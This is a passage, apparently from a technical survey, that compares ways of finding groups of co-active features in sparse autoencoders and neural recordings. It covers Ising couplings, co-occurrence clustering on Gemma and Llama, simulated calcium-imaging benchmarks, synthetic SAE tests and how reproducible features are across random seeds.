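Bhalla, Fel and colleagues therefore turned to the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

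p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_(i<j) J_ij sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires. The coupling J_ij measures how strongly features i and j are linked after the model has accounted for all the others. Two features that fire together only because both follow a third get a weak coupling. Strong negative couplings also count as evidence of a group, since we would expect them between features for Monday and Tuesday.

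Bhalla, Fel and colleagues compared five scores on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability that one feature fires when another does separated the three concepts most clearly. Pearson correlation and the cosine similarity of the atoms failed to separate them. This test was small, and its features were chosen with the help of labels. On a full SAE, however, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels, and it found a new group for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. The researchers still regard such grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

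Another option is to build the groups into the dictionary. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) describes block-sparse featurizers, which replace single atoms with sets of atoms that switch on together. It notes that training may not put a whole concept in one set even when the set has room for it, and uses labelled regions of images to guide training.

### Broad groups in Gemma 2

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, is the best-known study of co-firing features. It used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Li, Michaud and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and split up to 1,024 tokens from each document into blocks of 256. They counted two features as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere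 in the same block, even on different tokens.

They tried five scores for the links, including the Jaccard index and phi. The table shows the other three for the five-unit example, with every column treated as a block.

| Score | How it compares two features | Units 1 and 3 | Units 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | Share of blocks in which both fire or neither does | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Dice | Twice the blocks with both, divided by the sum of each feature's blocks | 0.71 | 0.20 |
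| Overlap | Blocks with both, divided by the blocks of the rarer feature | 1 | 0.20 |

Phi is the only one of the five measures that doesn't link the independent units 1 and 4. Simple matching is especially misleading for rare features because it counts blocks where neither feature fires as matches. Two independent features that each fire in 1% of blocks match in 98% of them.

Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, choosing the number of groups themselves. When they used the phi coefficient and two groups, one group fired mainly on computer code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five scores.

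To label the groups, they ran another 10,000 documents through the model and noted which group had the largest share of its features active in each block. The Pile records the source of every document, so they could see which kinds of text each group tended to fire on. This describes the groups but hardly tests them, because the clustering had already grouped features that fire in the same documents.

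Li and colleagues call the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain, where neurons with similar functions often lie close together. If the analogy holds, features in the same group should have atoms that point in similar directions. To test this, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their atoms and measured how well the two clusterings agreed, using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusterings. They also trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's co-firing group from the direction of its atom, and tested it on the 20% of features they had held back. Phi gave the closest match on both tests.

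The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than when they replaced the atoms with random directions.

### What the standard deviations measure

These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the two clusterings agree. With 16,000 features, chance agreement varies very little. If both clusterings had two groups of equal size, for example, we would expect 50% agreement by chance, and agreement on about 64% of the features would put the mutual information some 950 standard deviations above chance.

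A close match would still be weak evidence about function. An SAE can rebuild an activation vector only from atoms that point partly in its direction. If the model's activations on code occupy their own region of the residual stream, features that fire on code will tend to have atoms pointing towards that region. They will then co-occur and have similar directions, whether or not the model uses them together. Shuffling labels or using random directions removes this connection, so almost any SAE trained on several distinct kinds of text should score better than these baselines.

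The 256-token window also favours grouping features by topic. On average, 41 of the SAE's features, or about 0.26%, are active on a token. If all features fired equally often and independently from token to token, each would appear in almost half of all blocks. Real features fire in bursts, so the true share is probably lower, but a long block still links many features that never fire on the same token.

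Two features can be strongly correlated just because they share a topic. Suppose 10% of blocks are about mathematics, and two features each appear in half of these blocks, independently of each other, and in no others. Their phi coefficient across all blocks is 0.47. A stricter control would shuffle each feature's record only among blocks from the same kind of document. This would preserve the effect of topic and show whether the features were related in any other way.

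Long windows have an advantage because features for Monday and Tuesday may never fire on the same token but often fire in the same paragraph. The window therefore has to be long enough to group the features of one concept, but short enough not to group every feature related to one subject.

Clustering features by their directions doesn't require choosing a window. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this method because features with similar directions write to similar parts of the residual stream, and so may together encode one variable. The results with colours, days and temperature suggest that this can fail for small groups. These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, because directions can distinguish code from prose without distinguishing one concept from another.

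### Networks compared with the cortex

A researcher can also describe the shape of the whole graph instead of dividing its features into groups. Deng and Jin's *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* does this for two small Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The units are features of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing that input. For each layer, Deng and Jin built a co-activation network of 16,384 features, using a million tokens of educational web text.

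Both models reproduced four properties of networks in the cortex, at similar values:

- Small-world structure, in which a unit's neighbours are often linked to each other, yet a few steps connect any two units.
- Communities with many internal links.
- A few hubs with very many links.
- A partial mismatch between structural connections and patterns of joint activity.

Deng and Jin also found that the hubs and communities had interpretable meanings, including tokenisation, syntax, semantics and morphology. The links between successive layers changed with depth, from directed to broadcast to focused. Deng and Jin suggest that learning to predict the next token pushes a model towards a cortex-like organisation.

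Whether the resemblance is informative depends on what else would produce it. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper on applying methods from network neuroscience to language models, argues that such claims "mainly report preprocessing choices" unless researchers specify the graph and a suitable null model. For small-world structure, the usual measure is

σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand),

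where C is how often two neighbours of a unit are linked to each other, L is the average number of steps between units, and the "rand" values come from random graphs. The random graphs should have the same density of links as the real one. For claims about hubs, every unit should also keep its number of links.

Even this comparison may be too lenient for graphs built from correlations. Correlations constrain one another, so strong ones tend to form triangles, which raise C above its value in a random graph regardless of what the network computes. A co-activation graph from shuffled activations or from an untrained model would be a stricter comparison.

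Rare features create some links by chance. In a sample of one million tokens, two independent features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens should fire together about once. But 16,384 features form 134 million pairs. If all the features fired independently at this rate, about 490,000 pairs would fire together at least five times, giving each feature an average of about 60 accidental neighbours.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features, including some in Gemma 3, are "neurons in disguise". Some of the communities may therefore be groups of ordinary neurons. Such groups would still be real, but researchers could have found them without a dictionary. *A Path Already Walked* proposes testing whether communities correspond to functions by comparing them with independently labelled functions, such as copying text or refusing a request.

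### Communities from mutual information

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues looked for much smaller groups. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on a version of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded whether each feature fired anywhere in each text sample. They then scored every pair by mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one feature from knowing whether the other fired:

MI(g, h) = Σ_(a,b) p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

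Here a and b are each 1 for firing or 0 for not firing, and H_g and H_h are the entropies of the two features' records. Dividing by √(H_g H_h) limits the score to between 0 and 1. In the five-unit example, the normalised score is 1 for units 1 and 2, 0.44 for units 1 and 3, and 0 for units 1 and 4.

They linked the top 1% of pairs, ran the Leiden algorithm, and discarded communities with fewer than four features. This left 814 groups, with all other features unassigned. The 1% rule fixes the number of links in advance, even if some of them are weak. With 65,000 features, it keeps about 21 million links, or roughly 650 per feature.

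Mutual information has no sign, so two features that never fire together can score as highly as two that always do. *ISBC* (2026), a study of yes-or-no codes for text, selected 160 links by mutual information, found that 51 were negative, and clustered only the positive ones. The problem is small for rare features. Two features that never fire together have a normalised score of only 0.002 if each fires in 1% of samples, but 1 if each fires in half of them. The problem matters more with long windows, which make every feature more common.

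Many of the 814 groups appear to correspond to topics, as we would expect when the window is a whole sample. One covers texts about Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship. Other groups concern style, such as formatting or stock phrases for refusing a request, which can recur across many topics.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues used about 260,000 pairs of responses, each with one preferred response, to predict which groups would become more active after training on these preferences. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second method, which formed groups separately from the prompts and from the differences between responses, did less well (R² = 0.58). The first result shows that the groups carry useful information about the training data, but not that the grouping was necessary, since single features or arbitrary groups might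 have predicted the changes too.

### Window, threshold and filter

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, varied the window while keeping the same text, a biology textbook, and the same features, taken from SAEs on Gemma 2. They counted a feature as present in a sentence if its highest activation there passed a threshold set for that feature, and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence within it. They scored pairs of features with the Jaccard index and kept each feature's strongest links.

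They then assigned each feature to the chapter where it was most prominent and checked whether linked features shared a chapter. The match scores in the table measure how well groups in the graph match the book's divisions. Higher is better, and scores can exceed 1.

| Window | Link weight within a chapter | Match with chapters | Match with subchapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% | 2.01 | 0.85 |
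| Paragraph | 81% | 2.19 | 0.84 |
| Subchapter | 58% | 1.11 | 0.23 |
| Chapter | 23% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The longest window, a whole chapter, recovers chapters worst. A feature counts as present in a chapter if it fires in just one sentence, so one stray activation counts as much as a hundred. A book also has far fewer chapters than paragraphs or sentences, which leaves little data for telling features apart. Paragraph windows recover the chapters slightly better than sentence windows. The 256-token blocks of Li and colleagues are about as long as a long paragraph, so their very broad groups probably result more from choosing two or three clusters than from the window length.

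The absolute scores depend partly on how the features were filtered. Winnicki and colleagues first removed features that were rare in the biology book. They ranked the rest by how much more active they were in that book than in history and geology textbooks, and by how concentrated they were in particular parts of the biology book. An automated review of example sentences then kept only features with a visible and distinctive biological meaning. This process favored features concentrated in one chapter, which makes the chapters easier to recover. The comparison between the four windows is fairer because the same filter was applied before all of them.

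Filtering helps because features for punctuation, formatting and common phrases fire almost everywhere and can connect groups that otherwise have little in common. But it also limits which kinds of groups can appear. This filter would probably remove a group that handles definitions or comparisons, because such a group would be equally useful in a geology textbook.

A link between two filtered features can still be misleading. Winnicki and colleagues found a link between a feature described as "yellow" and one for national parks. The sentences in which both fired were mostly about Yellowstone, so the link came from the park's name rather than the colour. They therefore label links by comparing sentences in which both features fire with sentences in which only one does.

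The three studies that form groups or map regions of features made different choices at almost every step.

| | Li and colleagues | Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues | Winnicki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 256 tokens | Whole sample | Sentence to chapter |
| When a feature counts as active | Activation above 1 | Any firing | Above its own threshold |
| Links | Scores for all pairs | Top 1% of all pairs | Strongest links of each feature |
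| Filter | None by subject | Drops groups with fewer than four features | Keeps biological features |
| Result | Two or three broad groups | 814 communities | Regions that match parts of a textbook |

A single activation threshold is simple, but it can exclude a feature whose activations are always small. A separate threshold for each feature avoids this. Similarly, keeping only the top 1% of all pairs as links can leave a feature with no links if its best partner is only moderately similar. Keeping each feature's strongest links instead gives every feature some neighbours, including features that belong to no group.

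The score and the clustering settings also change the result. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) shows a community of 11 features for C++, found with Jaccard links. A community of 24 features found with Pearson links mixed two unrelated names, "allen" and "adams". These are single examples, so they don't prove that Jaccard is better. In *ISBC*, raising Leiden's resolution from 0.5 to 1 to 2 increased the number of communities with more than one member from 10 to 11 to 15.

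The number 814 is therefore not an estimate of how many ensembles the model contains, and an SAE trained from a different seed would produce partly different features to group. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found components of co-activating features from a handful of prompts, so a broad corpus isn't essential. We don't know the true groups in any of these models. The textbook's chapters come closest to an outside standard, but they divide the text by topic, and the model's computation may not be divided the same way.

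## Tests on data with known groups

Nobody knows the true groups in a real network, so a researcher who finds ten ensembles in a recording can't check whether ten is right. With simulated data, the researcher decides which units belong together, generates activity from these planted groups, and checks whether a method finds them. Researchers have tested both assembly detectors and sparse autoencoders this way, but on very different kinds of data.

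### Simulating a calcium recording

Mölter and colleagues simulated calcium recordings, with ten assemblies among 469 neurons in the standard setting. They placed the neurons on a hexagonal grid, chose a random centre for each assembly and scattered points around it. Each assembly consisted of the neurons next to at least one of its points, 16 on average. The detection methods did not use the neurons' positions.

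Each neuron fired at random, at its own background rate of 1 to 6 spikes per second. About once every 100 seconds, an assembly became active for half a second and its members fired six times as fast. Neurons outside the assemblies had bursts just as often, but each at its own times, so bursts alone did not distinguish members from other neurons. Each spike raised the neuron's fluorescence, and this increase halved every second. A simulated recording lasted an hour and had 7,200 frames.

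The comparison covered eight procedures. Four start from correlations between neurons. They combine either ICA or promax with one of two ways of counting the assemblies, the Marchenko–Pastur bound or a threshold from data with each neuron's record shifted in time. The other four compare whole frames. They are similarity graph clustering, frequent item set mining, a method called CORE that clusters averages of similar frames, and a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the similarities between frames. None of the eight clusters a graph of neurons, so the comparison doesn't test modularity.

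### Scoring the match

Mölter and colleagues scored each result by its "Best Match" with the planted assemblies. The similarity of two assemblies is their Jaccard index, calculated on members instead of columns. For every planted assembly, we take its highest similarity to any detected one, and for every detected assembly, its highest similarity to any planted one. The score is the average of all these values. The table shows the scores for some of the different methods' answers to the five-unit example, where the correct answer is {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}.

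| Groups found | How they can arise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} | Maximising modularity | 0.83 |
| {1, 2}, {4, 5} | ICA, if the threshold excludes unit 3 | 0.67 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | An SAE with an extra atom for the combination | 0.92 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | Modularity at a low resolution | 0.60 |

The score penalizes missed overlap lightly, since a partition cannot represent the shared unit but still gets 0.83. Many extra groups lower the score more. Mölter and colleagues therefore also calculated a more lenient version that keeps only the detected assemblies closest to the planted ones.

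### Which detectors found the assemblies

Similarity graph clustering and ICA with shifted data did best on the simulations. Their scores stayed close to perfect until the added noise reached a standard deviation of about 2, then declined slowly. Mölter and colleagues plot the scores separately for each condition, so there is no overall margin to report.

The rule for counting assemblies mattered as much as the algorithm. With the Marchenko–Pastur bound, promax found more assemblies as the number of neurons rose from 217 to 919, although the true number stayed at ten. When the count was based on shifted data instead, promax often did about as well as ICA. ICA also did well with the Marchenko–Pastur bound, but only after Mölter and colleagues added a test to discard components in which no neuron stood out.

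Every method got worse as the assemblies shared more neurons. Mölter and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared neurons divided by the size of the smaller assembly, and raised the average from 0.05 to 0.35. (The overlap in the five-unit example is 0.33.) Small assemblies were also hard to find, even for the best methods.

Rarely active assemblies were also a problem. ICA and graph clustering found a stable number of assemblies only when the recording lasted more than half an hour, or when each assembly was active more than once every 200 seconds in an hour-long recording. Both limits correspond to about 18 activations per assembly. When activations were rarer, promax with shifted data did better than either method.

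The simulations barely test what happens when assemblies are active together. At the standard settings, we would expect only about eight coincidences among roughly 360 activations, but in the five-unit example, a fifth of each ensemble's activations coincide with the other's. Rare coincidences probably help the methods that cluster frames, because those methods have trouble when assemblies are often active together.

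### A test on real zebrafish

Mölter and colleagues also used a recording of 160 neurons in the optic tectum, a visual area of the zebrafish brain. They showed the fish spots in 11 positions, 20 times each, and defined a reference assembly for each position as the neurons that responded much more to a spot there than to the average spot. Because the responses to three of the spots were weak and overlapped, they expected a good method to find 8 to 11 assemblies.

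| Method | Result on simulated data | Assemblies found in zebrafish |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity graph clustering | Very good | 8 |
| ICA, shifted data | Very good | 5 |
| ICA, Marchenko–Pastur and extra test | Often nearly as good | 2 |
| Promax, shifted data | Often nearly as good | 5 |
| Promax, Marchenko–Pastur | Poor, especially with many neurons | 16 |
| CORE | Good in some conditions | 1 |
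| SVD | Often the right number, but wrong members | 5 |
| Frequent item sets | Too many assemblies | 27 |

Graph clustering matched the reference best, followed by promax and ICA with shifted data. This is useful evidence, but the reference is not ground truth. It contains only groups driven by the spots, so a method would score lower for finding a real assembly that was active spontaneously. The responses also stood out from the background much more than in the simulations, which may favour graph clustering because it uses only the most active frames.

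A later test, in *Scalable and accurate method for neuronal ensemble detection in spiking neural networks*, used seven planted ensembles of 20 to 40 neurons among only 100 neurons, so a neuron belongs to about two ensembles on average. The test matches ensembles by when they are active rather than by their members. The method's own developers ran it, so it doesn't replace an independent comparison. Another later test, in *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, used a more realistic simulation with 211,712 neurons and ten known input patterns. But its assemblies emerged from the simulated circuit instead of being planted, so there is no correct list to compare with.

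### When can an SAE recover the true features?

To test dictionaries, researchers plant directions instead of sets of neurons in simulated data. They make each activation vector a sum of a few true features, then check whether the SAE's atoms point in the same directions as those features.

Chen and colleagues proved that one training method can recover all of them under certain conditions. Their method adjusts each SAE feature's bias until the feature is active on a chosen share of inputs, so it needs no sparsity penalty. The main condition limits how often true features occur together. If there are n of them, the co-occurrence measure is

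ρ₂ = max over pairs i ≠ j of (inputs with both i and j) / (inputs with i).

ρ₂ is the largest share of one feature's occurrences in which some other feature is also present. It is 0.2 in the original five-unit example. In the nested version it is 1, because ensemble 2 never occurs without ensemble 1.

The theorem requires that ρ₂ is far below 1/√n, each input contains only a few features, the features' directions are random, no feature is much rarer than the others, and the SAE is wide enough. Under these conditions, training aligns at least one SAE feature almost perfectly with each true feature. The proof uses a simplified SAE with a fixed bias and an output so small that its features train independently of one another.

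Chen and colleagues tested the condition with 256 true features in 48 dimensions, three per input, and an SAE with 2,048 features. They counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE feature had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more with it. The share recovered fell sharply as ρ₂ approached 1/√256, or 0.0625.

The theorem guarantees success well below the threshold but doesn't prove failure above it. The evidence for failure comes from this experiment, which used one training method and one value of n, so it doesn't show that the threshold moves with 1/√n. If the threshold does move this way, the condition is very strict. With 16,384 true features, the threshold would be 0.008, and a feature for Paris would exceed it if 1% of its occurrences also involved a feature for France. However, ρ₂ depends on the worst pair, so an SAE might still recover most of the other features.

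Unequal frequencies also hurt recovery. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues made half of 384 features rarer than the rest. Recovery dropped markedly once the rare features occurred less than 30% as often as the common ones. A version of the method that gives groups of SAE features different target frequencies still found many of the rare features even when they occurred less than 10% as often as the common ones.

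### Larger synthetic tests

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on each input, independently of one another. They gave the sparse autoencoders ideal settings, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active per input. They counted a known direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction exceeded 0.8.

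When all true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so its first features must also reconstruct the activations reasonably well on their own.) When frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

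An atom can have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with an ensemble and still be wrong. In the nested five-unit example, the incorrect atom (1, 1, 2, 1, 1) has a similarity of 0.82 with ensemble 2, so it would count as a recovery at a threshold of 0.8 but not at the stricter threshold that Chen and colleagues used.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a test closer to what we expect in language models. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of them form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. Others are weakly correlated, and a few are far more common than the rest. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the models themselves.

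The main score, F1, treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matches best. It combines precision (how often the detector is right when it fires) and recall (the share of occurrences it catches). Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contain enough information to do better. The scores are not fully comparable, because several SAE features can match the same true feature. The average then counts that feature more than once and leaves out true features that the SAE missed.

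Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed one condition at a time. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 but usually improved the reconstruction, probably because an atom can mix features that occur together. Letting each feature's strength vary more made the atoms' directions more accurate but lowered F1, because weak activations are hard to distinguish from interference. They also tested matching pursuit SAEs, which select active features one at a time. When the true directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the true features less well.

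The nested features in this benchmark have a ρ₂ of 1, far above the threshold in Chen and colleagues' experiment, yet the SAEs still learned many useful detectors. This suggests that high co-occurrence between some pairs of features doesn't necessarily ruin the whole dictionary.

The two synthetic studies found different types of SAE to be best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 active features, its average similarity to the true features was 0.31, against 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, but they found Matryoshka better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU after adapting Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of features that almost never fire. Training details may therefore matter as much as the type of SAE, and neither ranking seems settled yet.

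### Random dictionaries on real models

When the true features are unknown, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. To test how much these scores depend on learning a good dictionary, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use the one or five most relevant features to detect a concept. Causal editing measures whether changing the features can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

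| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is therefore too strong. Each SAE also had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

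The baseline that does best in causal editing is only partly random. Its atoms must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, but they can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline's encoder can also learn freely. The fully random decoder is a fairer test, and it does much worse in causal editing. But its probing scores are surprisingly high, so good probing results are weak evidence that the atoms are right.

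Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reached a similar conclusion about probing with known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and matched their atoms one-to-one with the true directions. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. But for almost every SAE, a classifier using 16 of its features detected a single true feature with over 99% accuracy. Probing accuracy generally rose with dictionary quality, but it was too close to its maximum to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Another common score, which measures how well removing SAE features corrects a biased classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

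### Comparing the two sets of tests

| Condition | Assembly detectors | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | All eight procedures get worse | More overlap between directions makes matching pursuit SAEs less accurate |
| Groups active together | Hardly tested | Sharp failure near 1/√n in one test; slightly lower F1 in another |
| Rare groups | ICA and graph clustering need about 18 activations | TopK falls from 99.9% to 43% when frequencies vary |
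| Noise | ICA and graph clustering tolerate moderate noise | The tests add no measurement noise |

"Overlap" means different things in the two columns. Two assemblies overlap if they share neurons, but two planted directions can both have weights on every coordinate and still be at right angles. The clearest problem common to both columns is finding rare groups. An SAE usually has far more data than assembly detection does, but it also has far more features to learn, and rare features contribute little to the average loss.

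Clustering a graph of units is the least tested of the three families under these conditions. Feldt and colleagues simulated groups of equal size with no overlap, and Yu and colleagues compared clustering methods on real language models, where the true groups are unknown.

None of these studies runs all three families on the same data, and neither kind of simulation would suit all of them. In SynthSAEBench, PCA and ICA could find at most 768 of the 16,384 features, and clustering the coordinates would make little sense because they are arbitrary mixtures of features. An hour-long calcium recording has only 7,200 frames, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE on 200 million examples. A fair comparison would need an intermediate case, such as a few hundred overlapping groups among a thousand units, with some groups nested and some rare.

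The simulations also leave out much of what makes real data difficult. In the simulated calcium recordings, signals don't leak between neighbouring neurons, and all members of an assembly increase their firing by the same factor. In the SAE tests, every feature is a single direction, which excludes concepts like years or colours that lie along a curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the settings are partly guesses. In all the tests with planted groups, the activity has no effect on any later computation, so a perfect score doesn't show that a method would find the groups a network uses.

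## Stability across random seeds and datasets

Researchers can test the groups they find in a real network by repeating the analysis and checking whether the same groups appear. If the groups differ, the interpretation depends on which part they repeated.

| What the researcher repeats | What stays fixed | Why the results may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The clustering | The activation matrix | Several partitions score equally well, or the search stops at a poor one |
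| The training of the dictionary | The network and the text | Several dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well |
| The recording, with other data | The network | Some groups are active only on certain inputs |
| The training of the network | The architecture and usually the training data | The new network has learned a different solution |

Agreement doesn't prove that a group is right. In the nested five-unit example, the dictionary with the absorbed atom has a lower loss than the correct one, so a well-trained SAE should learn the wrong dictionary from every seed.

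### Rerunning the clustering

A common score for the agreement between two partitions is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It looks at every pair of units and asks whether the two share a group. Let T be the number of pairs, a and b the numbers of pairs that share a group in the first and second partition, and n the number that do so in both. Two random partitions with the same group sizes would have ab/T such pairs in common on average, so

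ARI = (n − ab/T) / ((a + b)/2 − ab/T).

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement. In the five-unit example, each of the two tied partitions puts four of the ten pairs together, and two of those pairs are the same in both. The ARI is (2 − 1.6) / (4 − 1.6), or 0.17, although the partitions differ only in where they place unit 3. With 20 copies of each unit, the same disagreement would give an ARI of 0.35, so values from small and large sets of units aren't directly comparable.

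If repeated runs group unit 3 with each of the two pairs half of the time, the average ARI between two runs is 0.58. This average doesn't show that unit 3 causes the disagreement, but counts of how often any two units share a group do.

Some researchers judge reruns by a quality score instead, but similar scores don't show that the clusters are the same. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) divided 2,048 features of a GPT-2 SAE into ten clusters, comparing features by the tokens that surround their strong activations, not by co-firing. It labeled each feature with a type of token, such as letters or symbols, and measured purity, the share of features that have the most common label in their cluster. Over ten seeds, purity averaged 0.757 and hardly varied. But clusters based on the directions of the atoms had almost the same purity,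 0.754, even though their ARI with the original clusters was only 0.002. The reruns may well have produced the same clusters, but showing that would require a score that compares the clusterings directly, such as the ARI.

### Matching features and groups

Dictionaries need a different score because their features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one SAE doesn't correspond to feature 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair features across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They do this once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

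*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that matches each atom to the most similar atom in the other SAE, even if several atoms share a match. In their data, this rule and one-to-one pairing select almost the same features.

A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15, so a match is very unlikely to arise by chance. But two atoms 45 degrees apart can represent different things. If one run learned the correct dictionary for the nested five-unit example and another learned the absorbed one, all their atoms would match, because the wrong atom is similar enough to ensemble 2.

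Cosine similarity can't match groups if we retrain the network itself, because neuron 12 in the new network has no relation to neuron 12 in the old one, and the coordinates of the residual stream have changed too. Instead, we can run both networks on the same inputs, record how active each group is on every input, and correlate the records across networks. The Hungarian algorithm can then pair the groups to maximize the total correlation.

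Overlapping groups are harder to match between networks. Suppose a second network has the same two ensembles as the five-unit example, including a shared neuron, but in different positions. If we measure a group's activity as the average over its members, the correct pairing has a correlation of 1, but the wrong pairing still has a correlation of 0.6 because both averages include the shared neuron. Leaving that neuron out lowers the wrong pairing's correlation to 0.

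### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed that sets the initial weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, the figure was 42%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, making nine in total. About 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features must be much more reproducible than others.

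Smaller dictionaries usually have a higher share of matching features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features with a dictionary of 512, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest dictionary also allowed 64 active features per input instead of 32, which may explain part of the drop, since Paulo and Belrose found less agreement when more features could be active. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched on average when an SAE with 15 features was retrained with five seeds.

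Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 64 active features per token. A feature's reappearance rate is

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs that contain a match for feature i) / 95.

The paper calls a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. It reports that 52.2% of the features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. Elsewhere it gives 44.7% and 8.0% for the same layer and dictionary size without explaining the difference, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

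The average reappearance rate was about 75%, well above the 42% for Pythia. The different network, the dictionary half as large, and the matching rule that ignored the encoder could all have contributed to the higher rate.

In this study, the effect of dictionary size on stability depended on the model. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features at layer 7 fell from 8.0% to 5.1% in GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in Pythia 160M. A larger dictionary has more freedom in what it learns, but it also offers more candidates for a match, which may partly offset the effect of that freedom.

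Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. As training increased, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept growing slowly.

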